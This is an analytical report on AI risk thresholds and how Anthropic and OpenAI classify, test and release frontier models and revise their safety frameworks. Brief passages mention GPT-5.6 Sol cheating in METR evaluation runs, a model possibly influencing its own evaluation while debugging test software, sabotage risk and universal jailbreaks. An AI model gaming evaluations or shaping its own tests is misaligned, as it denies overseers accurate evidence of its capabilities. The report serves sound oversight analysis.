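None of these corrections brings the estimated harm from public access close to $1 billion. On the paper's assumptions, even a much weaker model that always fails the simulated attack adds $49.9 billion a year. A $1 billion limit would therefore exclude both models from public release, so it can't be used to decide where between them to set a threshold.

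Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model crosses the threshold if it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Evaluators must fix the harness, the number of attempts and a budget of 100 million tokens in advance, because models succeed more often with a larger budget. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the attack in none of its 10 attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2, and Mythos Preview in 6.

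The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to stop a single lucky run from deciding the result. It doesn't, because the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval it uses is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would therefore have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts, so two equally capable models could easily end up on opposite sides. Requiring two successes would reduce that chance to about 9%, but more models that can do the task would then fall below the threshold.

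Events in April 2026 show why a common minimum might still be worth having. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced extra safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the same simulation, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Both models would have crossed the proposed common threshold, but no existing law would enforce it. SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, so it would not penalise a developer for ignoring a common minimum that its framework omits.

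### Why biological weapons get no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same method to biological weapons and conclude that they can't yet propose a threshold. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the probabilities of getting through each one. Researchers can check their estimates for cybercrime against incident reports, but there have been almost no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, and nobody has observed one succeed at every stage. Experts therefore have to estimate how well a hypothetical attacker would do.

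Multiplying the chances of success at each stage does help to show what to measure. Suppose an attack had only two stages, planning with an 80% chance of success and laboratory work with a 1% chance. The overall chance would be 0.8%. Perfect help with planning would raise it only to 1%, because planning was already likely to succeed. Help that raised the laboratory stage from 1% to 10% would raise the overall chance to 8%. Most existing tests measure knowledge and planning, where models already score near the maximum, and very few measure the practical stages.

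Multiplying the probabilities of every stage can also make an attack look harder than it is. If an attacker has three independent ways to get through a stage, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 27%. Anterola and colleagues think acquiring the materials and delivering the weapon may both be stages of this kind.

One proposed future threshold would apply when a simulation that combines experts' estimates and carries through their uncertainty shows an uplift above a preset ratio such as 2, with the gains concentrated in the practical stages. Anthropic has used a ratio of 2 as a warning sign in its own trials. Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 and Opus 4.5 reached 1.97, but Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The company gave no confidence intervals, so Opus 4.5's closeness to 2 and the later drop could both be due to chance. The ratios also compare scores for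 written protocols, and a protocol that scores twice as high doesn't necessarily make an attack twice as likely to succeed.

### A speed limit for AI research

Automated AI research doesn't involve an attack that can be modeled, so Anterola and colleagues propose a limit on the speed of AI progress. A company would cross it if a model caused progress to be at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

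OpenAI's Critical level refers to progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the speed of progress, which the researchers interpret as lasting a year. The researchers treat the two as equivalent because each produces an extra year of progress. Twelve months at double speed produce 24 months of progress, and three months at five times the speed produce 15, so both gain 12 months.

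They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161 and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, a gain of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.66 times the trend of 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is below the threshold. Mythos Preview would have needed about 175 points to cross it.

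The result depends on the index having equal steps, which many benchmarks lack, and on keeping the old trend as the comparison. If the researchers recalculated the trend with each new model, progress could keep accelerating without looking unusual. Researchers also can't tell from the index whether AI caused the acceleration, since a company might have bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues reply that much faster progress would justify extra safeguards whatever caused it, because the other dangers would grow faster too.

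A bigger problem is that the two companies' thresholds are equivalent only in total extra progress. A company that progressed at four times the trend rate for a year would gain three extra years of progress without crossing a fivefold limit. Progress at Anthropic's doubled rate would never cross it. Limiting the accumulated extra progress would fix this. By that measure, Mythos Preview was about 0.6 years ahead of the trend, against a limit of one year.

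### Marginal risk and many small steps

Any calculation of added harm needs a baseline. Critics of marginal risk object that its baseline rises with every rival release, which leads to "risk creep".

In the imaginary example, the expected toll was 2,000 deaths a year before any model existed. Suppose the law lets each release add up to 500 expected deaths a year to the current total. Ten companies release models one after another, and each model raises attackers' chance of success by 10% over what was already available. The first adds 200 deaths and the tenth adds 472, so all ten are legal. Together they raise the expected toll from 2,000 to nearly 5,200. If the law had measured every increase from the original 2,000, it would have stopped the third release.

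Defenders of marginal risk reply that a release decision should depend on what it can change. Blocking the tenth model alone would prevent only 472 expected deaths, because attackers could still use the other nine. If the tenth were no better than the ninth, blocking it would prevent almost no deaths, and its customers would lose any benefit it offered.

This argument is strong for one company's choice but weaker for a government's, since a government can restrict all ten models together. It also rests on the assumption that the company's choice doesn't affect what its rivals do. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts weaker conditions, others face pressure to match it, so each company may cite rivals' releases that its own earlier releases encouraged.

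A careful marginal calculation would at least count only what attackers can get. A rival's model behind effective safeguards shouldn't raise the baseline as much as one that anybody can download. A regulator could also keep both baselines, judging each release by the risk it adds and tightening the rules for everyone once the total risk added since a fixed date passes a limit. Tighter rules would come too late for weights already published, which is a reason to be stricter about releasing weights from the start.

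### Lines stated as outcomes

California states its threshold as an outcome: 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. People can count deaths and add up damage, so this kind of threshold is much easier to apply after a disaster than a phrase like "severe harm".

A developer has to forecast whether anyone will attempt an attack, whether the model will contribute materially to its success, and whether a single incident will be large enough to meet the threshold. The law covers a foreseeable risk of such an incident but gives no probability at which the risk becomes too high. In the imaginary example, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is 18% without the model and 24% with a model that gives an uplift of 1.4. Any of these attacks would far exceed the threshold of 50, so the threshold doesn't help the developer decide whether an increase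 of six percentage points is acceptable.

The words "single incident" exclude harm spread across many small incidents. In the cybercrime calculation, extra phishing costs $19.2 billion a year, but this consists of nearly two million thefts of $10,000 each, all far below $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their annual totals and California's legal threshold measure different things, and use the $1 billion only as a rough guide to scale. For biology, the companies wrote their thresholds with mass-casualty attacks in mind, so a minimum based on them could miss an attack that kills 60 people, even though it would exceed California's threshold.

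SB 53 doesn't use this threshold to block a release. Some bills would block releases with a similar one, and the missing probability would matter much more there.

### What 166 experts thought

Schuett and colleagues, from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, surveyed experts about all of these kinds of threshold in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any of them. Of those who gave their details, 31% lived in the United States and about a fifth worked in the private sector.

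| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable estimates makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
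| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted risk estimates to inform release decisions, but on average they were neutral (0.00) about a strict rule, such as a ban on releasing any model above the threshold. This is consistent with their doubts about the estimates. They strongly agreed (1.49) that a company should further examine any model that exceeds a risk threshold before deploying it.

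They preferred two lines to one. A risk above the upper line would be unacceptable, and a risk below the lower one would need no further action. Between the lines, a company would have to keep adding safeguards until the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, an established principle in other safety regulation. They gave only mild support to each of three ways of choosing the numbers: expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about inferring acceptable risk from the risks people already tolerate in daily life, such as driving.

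Participants disagreed most sharply over whether training compute should define any thresholds. The survey didn't directly ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool for governing AI, but some participants wrote in the comment boxes that they doubted it.

People from companies also disagreed with other participants on several points. They leaned against separate thresholds for open-weight models (−0.42), which the others favoured (0.52). They were neutral about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others supported it (0.70). These gaps may be less reliable than they look. The private-sector averages are all exact twelfths, which suggests that the comparison included only about a dozen people from companies.

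## Deciding when tests cannot show which side of the line a model is on

When tests are inconclusive, a developer must still decide whether to release a model, and the outcome depends on where the burden of proof lies. If the developer may treat the model as safe until tests show that it has crossed the threshold, it can release the model with ordinary safeguards. If the developer must first show that the model is below the threshold, the same model needs stronger safeguards.

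For example, when METR left out the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, nobody could have shown from the result whether the model was above or below the hypothetical 40-hour limit.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used precautionary classification, which means treating a model as above a threshold because tests cannot show that it is below. Anthropic said its 2025 policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. OpenAI has instead described its strict treatment of uncertain models as a choice.

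Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, distinguish an inability argument, that the model can't do the dangerous thing, from a control argument, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could. A developer that places a model above the threshold as a precaution gives up the first argument and relies on the second. It then has to show that its safeguards work, but no longer has to settle what the model can do.

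### How much doubt is too much

No test removes all doubt, so a developer needs some idea of how much doubt it will accept. It can use a simple decision rule to calculate that amount.

Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold. Let *F* be the cost of putting stronger safeguards on a model that didn't need them, including delay, lost sales and legitimate questions that the model refuses. Let *M* be the cost of releasing a dangerous model without those safeguards. Treating the model as above the threshold wastes *F* if it is really below, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Treating it as below costs *M* if it is really above, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*. The developer should therefore treat the model as above when

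*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

With *F* = 5 and *M* = 100, the cut-off is 5/105, or 4.8%, so a model with a 10% chance of being above the threshold gets the stronger safeguards. If a rival is about to release a similar model, delay may do more harm. If that raises *F* to 20, the cut-off rises to 16.7%, and the same model is released without the stronger safeguards even though the evidence about it hasn't changed.

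A company can reasonably consider costs, but people outside it see only the decision, so they can't tell whether better tests lowered *p* or a deadline raised *F*.

*M* should include only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they would stop half the harm, *M* falls to 50, and with *F* = 5 the cut-off rises to 9.1%. A company with poor safeguards has less reason to use them. It may do better to hold the model back, which prevents all the harm but costs more.

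The rule also shows how much further testing is worth. At *p* = 10% and *F* = 5, the safeguards waste 4.5 on average, so even a perfect test is worth at most 4.5. At *F* = 20, the developer releases the model without the safeguards at an expected cost of 10, so a perfect test is worth at most 10. A company with cheap safeguards therefore gains less from finding out whether it needs them.

These numbers are invented, and companies don't put real ones in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

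### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the safeguards it required for models above its CBRN-3 threshold, although it had not established that Opus 4 was above that threshold.

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to *Claude 4*, a primer that summarises the system card, the control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. That is a 2.53-fold uplift, below the threshold of 2.8. If the control group had averaged 22%, the uplift would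 have been about 2.9. With groups this small, the trial could not show which side of 2.8 the model was on.

Other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Opus 4's result | Anthropic's mark for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons knowledge | Better than experts on 17 of 33 questions | 27 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | No design both worked and evaded the screening | A design that does both |
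| Virology questions with images | Above the expert average | The expert average, 22.1% |
| First long virology task | 0.83 | 0.8 |

The mark for the last test comes from a system card Anthropic published in 2026, and the rest from its card for Opus 4. The first result was slightly worse than the previous model's, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. The third result had little value because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released under weaker safeguards, had also beaten the experts.

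When tests could not settle whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic relied on judgement. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the model's clear improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests, and the finding by outside red-teamers that it was different in kind from any model they had tested. The company concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

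After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had already decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections, whether or not it had determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and to start finding their flaws. The test results could hardly have led to weaker safeguards at launch, although they could have shown that Opus 4 needed stronger ones. Anthropic presented ASL-3 as a proactive step that its policy allowed. But by the company's own account of the burden of proof, the step was required, because the company had not shown that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold.

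### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user, and treated it as having High capability for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

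On many of the tests, the new model did about as well as its predecessor, o3. It scored no higher than earlier models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, though all the models beat the human average of 40%. It did better than the other models at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but fell short of the median expert's 42%. SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that mostly required a thorough literature search, and it answered four, against an average of 1.5 for o3. In another part of SecureBio's testing, the agent apparently changed and began to answer after one short step of reasoning instead of a long series of searches. Its scores there fell below o3's, but they are weak evidence of what it could do when working normally.

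Seven specialists also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience by compressing days of research into minutes, but they found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI based its decision on the whole series of models. It considered earlier ones already "on the cusp" of High, and argued that small improvements can together carry a model across the threshold even if each looks minor. A developer that compares each model only with the last one may never notice the crossing, and this approach avoids that. But OpenAI could have made the same argument one model earlier or later, so it can't be used to decide which model precaution should start with. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's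 tests.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on X that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In August, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High, giving the same reason in almost the same words.

### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI next took a similar precaution for hacking ability when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. This was the first model that the company treated as High for cybersecurity (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

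The same problem arose at the next level, Critical, with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Benchmarks could not settle the question, because Astra scored 100% on one hacking test and below 50% on another. OpenAI also relied on expert assessments.

On 1 September OpenAI went further and named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. It began the release two days later, limiting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. In less than a month, OpenAI had gone from saying what it couldn't rule out to claiming what the model could do. Later tests could remove the earlier doubt without anyone having made a mistake, but OpenAI couldn't withdraw the new claim without saying it had been wrong.

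### The staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic was again unsure whether a model had crossed its higher thresholds, but this time it treated the model, Claude Opus 4.6, as below them. A model would cross one of these thresholds, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model scored too high on most of the automated tests for them to show that it was below this threshold. One test asked the model to make code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the company's standard tools and 427-fold with an experimental set. It failed some other tests. In a task to write a compiler, for example, it passed 66% of the complex cases, short of the 90% mark. Anthropic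 also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way, but thought the risk was small in this case.

Because the tests were no longer informative, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether there was a better than even chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the tools around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said it was unlikely. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

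Anthropic had also surveyed its staff about Opus 4. All the researchers judged the model to be below the threshold, and most of the test results supported that judgment. In 2026, Anthropic had to rely mostly on its staff survey to decide.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have biased the results, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. The questionnaire also asked about abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low estimates.

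The most damaging problem was that the lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic would still have reported 0 out of 16. A 40% chance is more than eight times the cut-off of 4.8% in the example above, and more than twice the 16.7% that applies when safeguards are expensive. The survey measured whether people thought the model was probably above the threshold, but under the burden of proof Anthropic had described in 2025, it had to show that a model was well below.

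METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic made its decision before those months of use, so the lack of reports can support Anthropic's conclusion but not the reasoning behind it.

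Formally finding that Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold would have changed little. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already applied to the model, and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk on 10 February, shortly after the launch, so that its compliance would not depend on a subjective judgement of what the model could do.

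The company did less about biological weapons. It wrote that the case for placing Opus 4.6 below CBRN-4, its threshold for help to state programmes, was "less clear" than it would have liked. In one trial, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Those with access to the model scored about twice as high as those without, but the graders did not broadly agree that any plan was likely to succeed. In another trial, experts using Opus 4.6 wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus and averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18.

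Anthropic had earlier said that an average below 4.5 errors would be an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered this figure to 1.8, reasoning that even a few errors can stop someone following written instructions in a laboratory. Opus 4.6's average did not fall below either figure, so the change did not affect this decision. A later model that averaged three errors would trigger the old warning but not the new one.

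In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi thinks the release was the right decision, but he describes Anthropic's process as "breaking down" and doubts that it would reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

### Staged release as a middle course

A developer can release a model in stages, giving it to selected users first and widening access later. This reduces the harm from misjudging whether the model is dangerous, because attackers have less access to a dangerous model than they would under a full release, and some customers can use a harmless one that would otherwise be withheld.

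Suppose holding a model back costs 20 if it is harmless, and releasing it to everyone costs 100 if it is dangerous. A staged release costs 8 in lost business if the model is harmless, and 10 if it is dangerous, because somebody may still steal or misuse it.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Full release | Staged release | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 8.0 | 19.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 8.2 | 18 |
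| 50% | 50 | 9 | 10 |
| 80% | 80 | 9.6 | 4 |

With these costs, staged release is the best option whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is between about 8% and 55%. A developer can therefore choose it without a precise estimate of that chance, which makes it attractive when tests are inconclusive.

Anthropic used this approach for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave access to selected organisations rather than the public, through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. This let defenders start repairing flaws before attackers had a model of similar ability. Anthropic restricted access even though its policy had no formal threshold for cyberattack. It had already found that Opus 4.6 saturated its cyber tests, scoring about 100% on one of them, and had abilities the tests didn't capture.

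Anterola and colleagues estimate that vetting customers would prevent more than 99% of the extra cybercrime that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause. The difference in harm between vetted and public access would still be large if their guesses about exposure were wrong by a factor of ten.

A staged release postpones the harder decision about when to widen access. The first users can report how well the model finds flaws and how often it fails, which is better evidence than a benchmark score. They can't show what criminals would do with it, because the developer chose them for being trustworthy. Their head start shrinks as rival models catch up, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had begun to do on the simulated corporate attack. If a developer widens access only because a rival has released something similar, it has learned nothing more about whether its own model is safe. It can guard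 against widening access for that reason by stating at the start what evidence would justify the next stage, such as the repair of a certain share of the discovered flaws.

### Whether companies are cautious only when it is cheap

Anthropic's two decisions can be criticised for treating doubt differently. In 2025, doubt was enough for it to apply the ASL-3 safeguards, which were ready. In 2026 it also had doubts about CBRN-4, but did not apply the next level. When Opus 4 came out, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the company's policy contained no public definition of ASL-4, which Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Still, a company can't apply safeguards as a precaution before it has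 worked out what they are, so its only cautious option is to delay the release for an unknown time, which makes *F* very large.

Cost may not have decided the matter, because the evidence of dangerous biological capability may have been weaker for Opus 4.6. People using the model made many critical errors, and expert red-teamers did not find it consistently useful for new ideas. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the company's estimates of *p*, *F* and *M*.

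Defenders of the companies can point out that the decision rule gives a lower cut-off when caution would cause little loss, but this defence works only if the company counts everyone's losses. A company bears most of *F* through lost sales, but the victims of an attack would bear most of *M*. If a company counts only a tenth of *M* in the original example, its cut-off rises from 4.8% to 33% when *F* is 5, and from 16.7% to 67% when *F* is 20. In the last case, it would release a model even if there were a 60% chance that the model was dangerous. The rule is a sound guide for society as a whole, but it does not justify leaving the decision to the company.

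Companies sometimes take precautions that hold up their own work. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity risk for Astra, it also paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

A better reply is that companies can decide in advance to make precaution less burdensome. Anthropic did this by starting to build the ASL-3 protections before any of its models needed them. It initially aimed its filters only at biological weapons and expected them to add only moderate computing costs. A company that prepares each level of safeguards one model early will rarely have to choose between an indefinite delay and an unprotected release. One that doesn't prepare can later cite the burden of delay as a reason to go ahead,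 although its own lack of preparation caused much of that burden.

### When every new model is High

Repeatedly classifying models as High out of precaution can also make the classification less informative. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and then gpt-5-thinking as High, acknowledging both times that it lacked definitive evidence. If every leading model is High because nobody can show otherwise, the label no longer distinguishes models that have passed the threshold from those that might have.

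The decision rule makes false alarms almost inevitable. If the harm of a needless classification is set at *F* = 5 and the harm of a missed danger at *M* = 100, a developer should accept up to 20 needless classifications to avoid one missed danger. Each classification may be sensible, but staff and customers who see a long run of false alarms may stop taking the label seriously and press the company to relax it.

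*Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological security, defends OpenAI's decision to classify ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, and lists it among the practices that other developers should copy. On this view, the label exists to trigger safeguards, which it can do without ranking models accurately. Outsiders therefore need to know whether the safeguards are in place. *ChatGPT Agent* criticises OpenAI for not saying whether it had implemented the security controls for High models, and argues that the standard is too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that it had.

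Taking unnecessary precautions also matters less if the next models cross the threshold anyway. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had met or passed Anthropic's marks on all but one of its ASL-3 tests, so by the company's own measures, it had at worst introduced Opus 4's protections early. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from models, which is a reason for caution about those measures.

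Companies could keep the safeguards but use one label for models that tests have shown to be above a threshold and another for models that tests have not placed on either side of it. They could also set a date for deciding each open case. Anthropic did part of this in 2025, when it promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 and said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if the model proved to be below the threshold, but it did not set a date for deciding.

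## How companies revise their thresholds, and commercial pressure

A company that can't show which side of a threshold its model is on can also rewrite the threshold. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and promised another rewrite in August 2026. A company may revise a rule because it has learned something, because the rule is about to cost it money, or for both reasons.

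### Anthropic's policy

In 2023, Anthropic considered its pledge to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy. According to its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company would stop scaling up its models or delay their release if they improved faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place.

The October 2024 rewrite kept the pledge but changed the testing. Anthropic had previously specified its tests in advance. After the rewrite, it instead had to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold, using whatever tests it thought best. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers. This put the burden of proof on the company, but it also let the company choose its tests after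 it had seen the model.

Anthropic also allowed six months of improvements to accumulate before a full reassessment, up from three, because the shorter interval had led staff to test often instead of thoroughly. It dropped a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation and a required sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically, but led to more testing and faster preparation. In the same rewrite, Anthropic tightened the policy in one respect by adding a threshold for automated AI research.

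The changelog's entry for October 2024 omits a change to the policy's escape clause that later mattered a great deal. Williams and Freund trace the clause's history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The pledge to pause therefore always had an exception, and from October 2024 an ordinary competitor could trigger it.

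In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups, and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. When it launched Claude Opus 4 two months later, the safety level ASL-4 still had no public definition.

#### The security standard of May 2025

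On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that the model would be the first to need. The standard is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, and had previously exempted companies from protecting against only one kind of insider, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders, with or without government backing. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights, since by Anthropic's definition they have access to the systems that process the weights or can request it for a limited time.

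Anthropic argued that the danger from such a model comes from large numbers of people using it without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, which reliably gets around a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft, and added that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. This argument is reasonable for an employee who sells the weights to one buyer. Having few capable employees also makes a public leak less likely, but a single employee who posted the weights online would still permanently give everyone a copy without safeguards.

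#### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. It divided its safeguards into those it would adopt whatever its rivals did and those it recommended to the whole industry. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections but moved security strong enough to keep out most state-backed thieves into the recommendations. It also removed wording that implied it would pause if it couldn't keep risk acceptable.

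Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, it had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Quick biology tests could no longer show whether the risk was low or high, and laboratory trials were too slow to settle the question. Second, governments had acted slowly and had shifted their focus towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

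Williams and Freund report another justification: Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Offering this justification means conceding the critics' main objection to letting companies judge their own models. Anthropic responded by reducing the consequences of such a declaration, though it could also have let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

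In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve it. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of them, an automated way of finding jailbreaks, almost three months early, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

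The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks and might give other companies an excuse to weaken their own rules. They came to see it more favourably because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

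That preference makes sense for readers of the policy, who get a more accurate forecast of what Anthropic will do, but its benefit for safety is less clear. Breaking a promise embarrasses a company even when it was likely to break it, and Williams and Freund acknowledge that publicly reporting unacceptably high risk won't cause the same reaction.

Version 3.0 also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and all references to cyber operations, without explanation. Anthropic had previously promised only to assess models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to consider giving access to capable models in phases. It did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April, about six weeks after deleting the passage on cyber operations.

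#### Five months of smaller changes

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it might pause even when no rule required a pause, and it let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the guarantee of access to a fully unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

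The July version also narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. If AI tools kept progress at its old speed when it would otherwise have fallen to half that, they would have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because the overall trend might continue unchanged. The company acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

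These revisions do not necessarily change what the law requires of Anthropic. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but Anthropic meets that requirement through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose criticisms appear in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls that document weaker and objects that it has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

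### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the April 2025 revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for safeguards. The company began publishing reports on its safeguards as well as on its models' capabilities. According to Fortune (2025), some experts praised OpenAI for publishing the update at all, while others were critical.

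OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune. Under the new framework, it may deploy a model with High capability once the model's safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. In the first version, a model would have reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI reasoned that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and should be handled in other ways. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the new version, agrees that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but doesn't accept that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it.

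The most disputed addition was a clause about rivals. According to The Decoder, it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not increase. Fortune reported, more starkly, that OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

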